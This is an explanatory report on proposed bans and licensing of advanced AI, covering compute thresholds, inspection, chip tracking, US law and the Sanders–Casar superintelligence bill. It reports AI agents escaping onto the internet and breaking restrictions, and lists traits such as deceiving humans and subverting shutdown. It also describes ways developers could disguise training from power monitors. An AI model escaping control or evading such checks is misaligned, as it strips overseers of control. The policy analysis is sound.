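# Who would be exempt from a ban on AI development: licensing, government exemptions and the burden on everyone else

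## What is the difference between banning an AI system and licensing it?

A ban on AI development is a law or treaty that forbids people to build or use certain AI systems, usually the most capable ones. Under an absolute ban, no official can grant anyone permission. A licensed ban applies to everybody who does not hold a license, which is official permission for a named holder to do what the law otherwise forbids, on stated conditions. Drug makers have long been subject to a licensed ban. In the United States, nobody may sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Few people would call this a ban on medicine, but it does ban the sale of unapproved drugs.

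Most proposals to stop or slow advanced AI rely on licensing at some point, and many exempt governments. So it matters who could keep building and using powerful AI under such a law.

### How the idea arose

Calls for a pause and calls for licensing reached the public within two months of each other. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought this was far too little. His article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All* called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs with "no exceptions, including for governments or militaries".

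On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed licensing rather than a ban. He told a Senate subcommittee that the government might require licenses and tests for models above a certain level of capability. Some experts applauded the proposal and others disdained it, AIwire (2023) reported. The agency he proposed "could take that license away", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. Two years later he testified before the Senate again, and Fortune (2025) described that testimony as "worlds away" from his first.

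On 22 October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a "prohibition" on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most domains, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combined a ban with licensing in one bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced development, followed by a system of federal approvals.

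### What a ban would cover

Bans and licensing rules usually target frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts their number at hundreds of billions to trillions. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable computers without asking the developer, so many companies keep their weights secret and answer customers' requests over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

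Lawmakers need a way to tell a frontier model from an ordinary one, preferably before it is trained. Capability would be a more direct test, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that developers often learn what a system can do only after training it. Many proposals instead use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Scher and colleagues give about 4×10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, and about 5×10²⁴ for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B.

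Compute is also a practical target for enforcement. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* that software can be copied across borders at almost no cost, while AI chips are scarce, expensive and countable. He concedes that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. As algorithms improve, developers get a stronger model from the same number of operations, so a fixed limit becomes less strict each year.

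A law can forbid one act involving an AI model while permitting another. Training creates the model's weights, and possession means keeping a copy of them. Internal use means that a developer uses its own model without releasing it to customers, for instance to write code or to help design a successor. Release means offering the model to others, as a service or as a download. Customer use comes last and is the only one of these acts that most people ever perform.

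Whom the law affects depends on whether it restricts training, release or possession. If it restricts only release, a lab can still build the most powerful model in the world and keep it for itself. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, takes roughly this approach. Developers who deploy an advanced system without complying with its terms would owe at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A law that restricts only training leaves every existing model in service. *The Closing Window* (2026) defends this gap because existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous, but adds that governments would also have to monitor the use of models if someone created one that was. Only a restriction on possession would apply to a hobbyist who keeps a downloaded model on a hard drive.

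The Sanders–Casar bill would cover nearly every stage of developing and using an AI system. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a covered system "either internally or externally", according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI might do* (2026). Some proposals start earlier, with research. Scher and colleagues would restrict work on better algorithms because a discovery could undo a limit on compute.

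### One model, four actors

The 2025 paper *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* uses "approval regulation" to mean licensing and certification that clear a product for development, production and marketing. It takes the FDA as a model for controlling development in stages. A drug maker moves from discovery through preclinical and clinical research to agency review. Under a similar system, an AI developer would have to argue that its model was safe to release before starting to build it.

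Suppose a company has designed a model called Heron that is more capable than any earlier model, and the law covers every step from training to customer use. The table shows what four actors could do.

| Actor | Absolute ban, no exemptions | Licensed ban, no exemptions | Licensed ban, governments exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | Nothing | Train, keep, use and sell Heron, within the terms of its license | The same, with a license |
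| Defense ministry | Nothing | Apply for a license, or buy access from a licensed lab | Train, keep and use Heron without a license |
| Ten-person startup | Nothing | Apply on the same terms as the lab, or buy access | Apply on the same terms as the lab, or buy access |
| Private user | Nothing | Use Heron as a customer, if the lab's license allows sales; no copy of the weights | Use Heron as a customer, if the lab's license allows sales; no copy of the weights |

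The absolute ban is the harshest of the three, but it treats everyone most equally. A private user who cares only about access to Heron is better off under the licensed ban, even though it favors the lab over him. On paper, the startup has the same right to apply for a license as the lab, but it can use that right only if it can afford the security, testing and lawyers, and can wait months for a decision.

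Strict license conditions can have the same effect as an absolute ban. Aguirre proposes tiers of licenses, from mere notification for weak systems up to quantitative guarantees of safety and controllability before development of the strongest. If no lab can give such guarantees, the top tier is in effect an absolute ban. He would also set a hard cap on compute, starting at 10²⁷ FLOP, which no license could lift. Scher and colleagues also combine a cap with licensing, but at much lower thresholds. They would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone.

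An absolute ban can still be temporary. The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. No licenses would be available until then, so the ban would be absolute while it lasted. The signatories differ over what to call this. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*). Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban".

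### Five ways to escape a ban

A license is the most visible exemption from a ban, but the holder has to apply for it and accept conditions and inspections, and can lose it. The other four exemptions require no application.

A state exemption covers a government, its military or its intelligence services. Lawmakers can write it into the law, or it can arise because the law doesn't mention the state, as when a statute binds "any person" and courts do not count an army as a person. An absolute ban can include such an exemption, and so can a ban with licenses. Under an absolute ban that exempts the state, no company could get permission to build Heron, but the defense ministry could still build it. Yudkowsky rejected any such exemption because, if the halt began in the United States, China would need to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage.

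A purpose exemption covers a stated use, such as research or defense against the banned system. A ministry might claim one for Heron to study how to stop a hostile copy. But the same weights can be used for attack and defense, so an inspector has to judge intentions, which are harder to check than chips.

A threshold exemption covers activity below a set size and is the exemption most useful to small actors. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, training below 10²² FLOP needs no approval, and anyone may keep up to the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 running at half speed would reach the threshold for approval in about two weeks and the threshold for prohibition in about four years. The startup could experiment freely but would soon need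 permission for a serious training run.

Grandfathering lets people keep what they lawfully held before the ban began. Scher and colleagues want current AI to remain in use, including models that exceed the limit they propose. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B both exceed it, so people could keep running them while nobody could lawfully train an equivalent. The ban would barely affect private users, but it would be a barrier to entry for new companies, because established rivals would keep models that newcomers could not lawfully train.

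### The claim that only the weak would be bound

Critics of AI bans argue that a ban would leave dangerous systems in the world and determine who gets to have them. In their view, governments would exempt themselves on national security grounds, and the largest firms would get licenses because they have the money to qualify and the contacts to influence the terms. Startups, academics, open-weight developers and private users would lose the right to build or hold advanced models, and would depend on the license holders for any remaining access. Supporters of a ban often fear that AI will concentrate power, yet the ban would do so by law. High compliance costs and a broad security exemption would be enough to produce this result, even if nobody intended it.

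For the charge to hold in full, several things would have to be true:

1. The law offers licenses or exemptions that the powerful can use. Against a ban like Yudkowsky's the charge fails at once.
2. Large firms can meet the license conditions for the systems that matter, and regulators do not refuse them.
3. Governments are outside the rule, in law or in practice, and can use their freedom. An exempt ministry that relies on private labs to train its models gains little if those labs may not train them.
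4. The rule reaches small developers and ordinary users. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would touch very few of them, while one of 10²² would catch a startup with half a million dollars' worth of chips.
5. They lose something they would otherwise have had and cannot easily replace with an older model or a licensed firm's service.

The charge combines two claims, that the powerful would be exempt and that everyone else would bear the burden, and one can be true without the other. A treaty might let every army build whatever it wants and still barely affect private users, who would keep today's models and were never going to train a frontier model themselves. A licensing law might bind the defense ministry as tightly as any company and still put a ten-person startup out of business.

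## How would licenses be used to enforce a ban on AI development?

Under a licensed ban, a regulator decides company by company and model by model what may go ahead. Suppose the company that designed Heron, the model in the earlier example, wants to build it lawfully. It has to find out whether the rule covers Heron, apply for a license, pass a review, train the model under inspection, get approval to release it and then keep the license. The regulator can see far more at some of these steps than at others.

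### Which models need a license

Most licensing proposals start from a compute threshold, and a developer can estimate in advance which side of it a model will fall on. The estimate needs two numbers: the model's parameters, which are the adjustable values that become its weights, and the tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the parameters afterwards. So:

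training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7×10¹⁰) × (1.5×10¹³) = 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP. If Heron has a trillion active parameters (those used for each token, which in some models are only part of the total) and is trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training takes 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore covers Heron but not the smaller model.

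Heron's designers could also lawfully avoid needing a license. Cutting the training data to 16 trillion tokens would reduce the total to 9.6×10²⁵, just under the threshold, and probably make the model only a little worse. A dishonest developer could also, for example, divide the run between two subsidiaries or leave part of the training out of the count.

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, tries to close such gaps with three kinds of license. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require a training license for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more. Data centers and cloud providers would need a compute license if their machines can exceed 10¹⁷ operations a second, and anyone who develops applications from a licensed model would need an application license. The regulator could also prohibit dangerous capabilities even in models below the thresholds.

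The compute license covers much smaller firms than the training license does. About 100 H100s, which would cost roughly $3 million at the 2025 price, reach 10¹⁷ operations a second at full speed. At a realistic speed, they would need about eight years to perform 10²⁵ operations. A small cloud company would need a license even though no customer could train a covered model on its machines alone. Without the low limit, a developer could rent from many small providers at once, but the limit also means that firms with no plans to build a frontier model need a license.

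### Before and during training

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a licensing system that becomes stricter as models become more capable. At first, companies only notify the government of a planned frontier training run. Later, they submit a risk assessment or a safety case, a structured argument like those nuclear power plant operators have to make. In the last stage, the regulator has to approve each run beforehand, as with rocket launches. The application would cover the model's expected capabilities and risks, the developer's information security, and plans for testing. ControlAI would add procedures for shutting down the AI system.

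Before the training run, the regulator has to judge a model that does not exist yet. The developer knows far more, including how its smaller prototypes behaved, and it can present an optimistic forecast without lying. But a refusal also has the fewest drawbacks at this stage, because the company hasn't yet paid for the run and there are no weights to steal or misuse.

Once training starts, inspectors can check the machines as well as the paperwork. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a site with resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and meters on the power supply and the network. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results. If doubts remained, they could cut the power. The Sanders–Casar bill would give the head of a new AI department complete access to labs' digital and physical infrastructure, according to *Democrats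 Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026).

At a site that inspectors already know about, the most likely deception is a false description of the work. An operator might say that its chips are answering customers' questions when they are training a model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect this with a power meter outside the operator's control. During training, thousands of chips compute at high power and then drop to lower power while they exchange results, about once a second. Answering questions doesn't produce this regular cycle. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

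The researchers tried eight ways to hide the cycle, and only one defeated the method. By drastically varying the amount of work in each round, the operator could hide training in up to 73% of the five-minute readings. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, this disguise also meant the operator needed 93–267% more compute to get an equally good model. If the same increase applied to Heron, the company would need roughly two to four times as many chips. The power data came from a model of a data center, not a real one, and other work with a similar cycle could set off false alarms. The results are promising evidence that inspectors could check a declared site, but the method would not help them find an undeclared one.

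Chips could enforce the license. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that would carry out a very large training run only with a cryptographic license, which is essentially a digital signature from some authority. The license would expire after a set time, so the authority could revoke permission by not renewing it. It could also require a separate signature for each run. Companies would find such a system hard to evade, but a government that held the signing key could secretly approve its own runs, even if the law gave it no exemption.

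### Finding a run that nobody declared

A company that expects to be refused a license may go ahead without applying. Whether it can get away with this depends on how much equipment it needs. A modern AI chip performs about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 35,000 chips perform 1.4×10¹⁹. Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), they would perform about 1.2×10²⁶ operations, enough to train Heron.

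| | 70-billion-parameter model | Heron | A copy of Heron in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 6.3×10²⁴ to train | 1.2×10²⁶ to train | About 2×10¹² per token |
| Chips | About 1,800 for 100 days | About 35,000 for 100 days | About 16 |
| Power | About 2 MW | About 35 MW | Under 0.1 MW |
| License needed to train above 10²⁶ FLOP? | No | Yes | Does not apply |

At the 2025 price of an H100, Heron's chips would cost about $1.1 billion. Few companies can supply them. TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three firms make the high-speed memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines used in production. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site. If Heron rents its chips, the cloud provider would see a customer renting 35,000 of them for three months, and ControlAI's compute license would require the provider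 to know the customer's identity. Any false explanation would also have to be plausible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives an example of one that would not be, in which a major AI company reports spending $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

Inspectors can also look for data centers that use a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find those above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is visible. Heron would need more than three times that much power. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide exceed 10 MW, and most of them presumably do ordinary work. Satellite images can give inspectors a reason to visit, but they can't show what the chips are doing.

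Chips sold before the tracking began are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners, and Heron would need only about 1% of them. A developer could also spread the training over many small sites. Hiding a training run also gets easier over time, because the work AI chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a run that draws 35 MW today would draw a little over 3 MW in five years, even if training methods did not improve.

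Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the threshold falls. Monitoring known sites gets more expensive but still works. A higher threshold is therefore easier to enforce and affects fewer people.

Running a finished model is much harder to detect than training one. If a thief copied Heron's weights and stored its trillion parameters at one byte each, they would take up about a terabyte, which fits in the memory of 16 H100s. At about two operations per parameter for each token, generating a million tokens would take about one sixty-millionth of the compute used to train the model. Satellites could not detect the equipment, and its buyer would not stand out among ordinary customers. Scher and colleagues would also let anyone keep 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. To enforce a ban on possession against the thief, the authorities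 would have to rely on informants and searches, or lower the limit until it covered ordinary computing.

### Approval, release and revocation

Once Heron is finished, examiners can test the model itself instead of relying on forecasts. This step most resembles drug approval, except that a model often changes after it is approved, when the company or its customers train it further or connect it to new tools. ControlAI's application license deals with this by approving an application automatically unless it makes the model significantly more capable. The developer will usually be the first to know whether an application does that, and has an incentive to conclude that it doesn't.

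If the company offers Heron over the internet, the regulator can ask for records of its use and order the company to shut the service down. If the company publishes the weights, the regulator has no effective control after approval. A regulator that is unsure about a model can therefore license a hosted service provisionally, but it has to be far more certain before it permits an open-weight release, so even an impartial regulator would tend to favor companies that keep their weights secret.

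For serious violations, ControlAI's regulator could withdraw licenses, delete AI systems and seek criminal charges. The Sanders–Casar bill would impose up to 20 years in prison on individuals and what *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* calls the "corporate death penalty" on companies. These threats should work best against a large lab, which has a known address, thousands of employees who might report it and a valuable license to lose. They are a weaker deterrent to an anonymous person with a copied model.

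### What happens if only release needs a license

This assumes that developers must get a license before training. If they need one only before release, the developer can use Heron as soon as it is trained, while customers and competitors have to wait for approval.

This matters a great deal if the model is good at AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff saw internal data on computing, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively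 estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Most of the tests had clear right answers, which real research often lacks. Even if the low estimates are right, the company's private use of its own models helps it build the next ones.

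Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model. The data no longer fit that pattern when unreleased models are included. A regulator whose authority began at release would see only the public models and could miss this.

Voluntary disclosure does not fill the gap. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below twofold and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with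 Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

METR had this access because Anthropic agreed to it, and Anthropic set the terms. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern about publication, but it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from a regulator bound to secrecy.

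A training license would only partly solve the problem. The regulator would learn that a large run was planned, but the license wouldn't cover using a finished model to write code or design experiments. The law would need a separate rule for internal use. ControlAI proposes one of the strictest, a prohibition on AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. Read literally, it would forbid the work that METR measured. A milder rule could require labs to report how they use unreleased models and let inspectors verify the answers. Without either rule, a licensing law would leave the largest developers free to use powerful models internally, where those models are most useful to them.

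### What US agencies could do without a new law

A government could begin with contracts instead of a statute. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends this as a way to build expertise while lawmakers prepare legislation, but concedes that a contract is least binding when a lab is ordered to stop. The lab could then withdraw from the agreement, reorganize itself or move the work abroad.

Existing US laws offer more force, but not a complete licensing system. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, asked whether agencies could use them to license AI hardware, the creation of frontier models and their distribution. Their short answer was "no". They did find several powers that would cover parts of the task:

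- The Defense Production Act, as it stood in 2024, let the president demand information from companies and give priority to certain contracts for national defense.
- Export rules require licenses to send some goods, software and data abroad. Bullock and colleagues thought further use of these rules for AI likely.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows sanctions on people and companies during a declared emergency.
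- Agencies can attach safety conditions to federal contracts, though a company that doesn't want the contract can ignore them.
- The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but Bullock and colleagues thought it unlikely to use this power for licensing.

None of these would put Heron through the steps described above. Export rules, for example, mainly concern what leaves the country, so a lab could still train the model and use it inside the country.

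The federal government came closest to the first step, notification, with Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. The order invoked the Defense Production Act and directed the Commerce Department to require reports on the training of powerful models, possession of their weights and safety test results. The department had begun collecting these reports by January 2024, but President Trump later revoked the order. Critics had objected that the act was about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues found the public arguments against the order legally dubious.

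Licensing would stretch the act much further than reporting did. Mark and Scher (2025) accept in *Governing AI R&D* that a generous reading might let the president tell cloud providers to serve approved customers first or refuse unapproved ones. But Congress wrote the act to secure scarce supplies for defense, and model weights are not scarce because anyone who has them can copy them. Mark and Scher think the risk of losing in court is too high for a licensing system to depend on the act.

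### Challenges in court

Two recent Supreme Court decisions make it hard for an agency to start licensing AI on its own. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency could decide a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it ended courts' deference to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to grant the power explicitly but would not have to list every measure.

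Even with that power, an agency would move slowly. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a significant rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90. The agency also has to draft the rule and answer the comments. If it wants ten or more companies to fill in the same form, it must also go through 208 days of notices and comments, followed by a 60-day review. Heron would take only 100 days to train, so a threshold could be out of date before it became binding. A court could also strike the threshold down as arbitrary if the agency had not supported it with evidence.

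Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from much of this procedure. Exceptions already exist for military matters and emergencies, and a government survey found that agencies had issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. But a faster process would disadvantage small developers, because the comment period is their main chance to object to conditions that only a large lab could meet. The large labs would probably be talking to the regulator anyway.

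License holders have constitutional rights that limit how a regulator can take a license away. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's license after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might be liable. Mark and Scher expect courts to give an AI company similar protection before it loses a license, except when the danger is immediate. They recommend licenses that expire, because a company has a weaker claim to renewal than to a permanent license. A developer that a regulator singled out for irrational reasons could also claim a denial of equal protection. A startup still applying for a license could claim much less protection than a company that already holds one.

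The First Amendment's protection of free speech raises a more basic problem. Drawing partly on a case about encryption software, Mark and Scher argue that it probably covers training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, and text that people produce with a model, but probably not weights, which are instructions to a machine. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these questions. If the protection applies, a release license is a prior restraint, meaning that people need the government's permission before they speak. Courts allow such licensing only with clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and the government must justify a refusal.

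That last condition is hard to reconcile with a safety case, in which the developer has to show that the model is safe. An examiner who was merely unconvinced might not have enough grounds to refuse a license. Regulators could avoid the four conditions if a court found their tests neutral toward the content of speech. But a test of whether Heron gives instructions for a biological weapon examines what the model writes. If a court treated that test as a restriction on content, the government would have to prove that it had a compelling interest and that the rule was narrowly tailored to serve it.

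Mark and Scher think the government could meet that standard, at least for weapons. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training to designated terrorist groups without requiring proof of an imminent attack. To show that the rule is narrow, Mark and Scher suggest modeling the tests on industry standards, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. This might satisfy a judge, but OpenAI and Anthropic would be two of the largest applicants, and much of the test would come from their own policies.

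An absolute ban would be more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge in the United States than a licensing requirement. Mark and Scher warn that if the First Amendment protects AI development, an outright moratorium comes close to a classic prior restraint. Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional unless the government can show direct, immediate and irreparable damage. American lawmakers who wanted to stop everyone equally would therefore have a legal reason to offer licenses instead, which would let the companies best able to qualify continue developing AI.

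## Whom would the bills before the US Congress bind?

The Sanders–Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House), would ban the most dangerous systems outright and impose a temporary halt, followed by licensing, on the tier below. Four other proposals rely on testing, audits or approval instead of an outright ban.

None of the bills is close to passing. Senators said in mid-September that no AI bill was about to advance, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if they want to try again. These drafts are the obvious place to start.

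### What the Ban Act forbids everyone

The bill bans any system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the second covers systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, used a wider definition in their summary of 3 September, which included systems that only match human performance across "a broad range" of domains. A model as good as people at most office work, but better at little of it, would have met that definition but would not meet the first definition in the bill they introduced three weeks later.

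The absolute ban also covers weaker systems that have even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason reports that this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The sponsors' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also mentions subverting shutdown commands.

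Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, "either internally or externally". The ban on development would mostly affect labs, the ban on funding would affect their investors, and the ban on possession would apply to anyone with a copy of the weights. Customer use isn't listed, and someone who sends questions to a hosted model doesn't possess it, so the lab would be committing the crime and the customer would only lose the service.

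No official could license a banned system, so the critics are wrong that licensed firms could go on using these systems after everyone else had to give them up. The word "internally" means the ban also covers private use, which laws that regulate only release do not. If Heron could greatly accelerate AI research, its developer could not sell it, use it privately or even keep the weights.

The sponsors have a recent reason to care about what happens inside labs. Their announcement describes an incident in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet without permission and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered the incident.

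The prison terms of up to 20 years would apply "in some cases", according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). MeriTalk explains that the "corporate death penalty" means forced dissolution. Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway, so a hobbyist who didn't know that a downloaded model had a forbidden trait should be safe from conviction, but a lab that kept training after seeing worrying test results would not be.

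### What a licensed company could still build

Below the absolute ban, the bill would pause work on "advanced" AI, which Stan reports means systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. By the earlier estimate for a modern chip, a developer would need about 2,900 chips for 100 days to reach this threshold. The chips would cost about $90 million at the 2025 price of an H100, although most developers would rent them. Heron would use 12 times as much compute as the threshold, and trimming its training data would not bring it below. Most startups train much smaller models, but they often adapt larger ones trained by others, some of which exceed the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, took about 3.8×10²⁵ operations. If adapting such a model counts as developing it, the pause could stop a startup whose own computing bill is tiny.

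The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which could take a long time. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after President Bush signed the law creating it, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies. The AI department would have to hire scarce specialists and write its rules from scratch. A president who disliked the department could also prolong the pause by failing to staff it, as could the Senate by refusing to confirm its leaders. Donald Trump, who told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, might prefer to declare the department ready as soon as possible.

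During the pause, established companies could presumably keep selling any advanced models that had no forbidden traits, while newcomers could not train competing ones. This resembles grandfathering, even if nobody intended it. But the pause would also stop established companies from training successors, and they would probably mind the limit on training more than newcomers would.

After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter, which is in effect a license. According to Roll Call, the company would submit a plan before development and get final approval before public deployment. A chartered company could therefore develop a powerful system for protein design, for example, and sell it once the department approved. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs".

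The company would need final approval before deploying the model publicly, so it might be able to use the model internally while it waited. But the absolute ban would still apply. A chartered lab could let an unreleased model answer its employees' legal questions, but could not use one that greatly accelerated its AI research, which is the internal use that would most help it get ahead of its competitors.

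Charters could still favor large firms, as any costly license does. A startup that sold access to Heron as part of its own product might also need a charter, depending on what counts as selling advanced AI. The critics' worry about licensing is therefore reasonable for ordinary chatbots and business software, but much less so for the systems that most concern the sponsors.

### Would the definitions ban today's models?

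Reason mainly objects that the bill would, by its sponsors' own account, ban AI that companies already use. When they announced the bill, the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list of forbidden traits. If the sponsors are right about the models, the leading labs would have to delete or cripple their main products. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that some companies could keep a model while they fixed it. Nobody yet knows how to reliably remove an ability such as deception without damaging the rest of the model.

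Deception is probably the broadest trait on the list, since even a small chatbot can tell a convincing lie if a user asks for one. The absolute ban on precursor systems depends on traits, not compute, so a literal reading could cover models trained with far fewer than 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, the open-weight models in the earlier example, both fall below that threshold, and many people have copies. The pause would not cover these models, but the ban might, and people who knowingly kept them could then face prison. Prosecutors are unlikely to charge thousands of hobbyists, but hobbyists should not have to rely on prosecutors' restraint.

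The research trait has a different problem because it depends on the word "greatly". METR's range for Anthropic runs from a speed-up of 1.1 times, which is hardly great, to 2.9 times, which surely is. An evaluator's choice of benchmarks could therefore determine whether a company is committing a crime. Reason argues that this dispute is unnecessary because the word "automate" has no such qualifier and current models already automate some research. The bill mentions "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, only once and doesn't define it.

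American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is vulnerable to a challenge on that ground, especially if prosecutors apply it to a trait outside the list of six. The definition of superintelligence also leaves room for argument about whether a system must beat an average adult or the best specialist in each field.

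Supporters have a good reason for banning precursors. If the law applied only once a system exceeded human ability, the first violator would already have a superintelligence, and inspectors would arrive too late. Any earlier trigger has to catch some systems that would have turned out harmless. The sponsors could still write a much better trigger by defining each trait with a published test, setting a minimum level of ability and excluding models below a certain size. Casar already seems to be considering a narrower law. Reason reports that he wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement in the next Congress and hopes for Republican votes.

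Whom the law favored would depend largely on how strictly the department read the list. If it read the list literally, hardly any frontier model could get a charter, and the largest labs would lose the most. A looser reading would leave officials to decide case by case whether a model deceives people or speeds up research too much. A large lab would have the data and lawyers to argue that its model qualified, which would make the critics' charge much more convincing.

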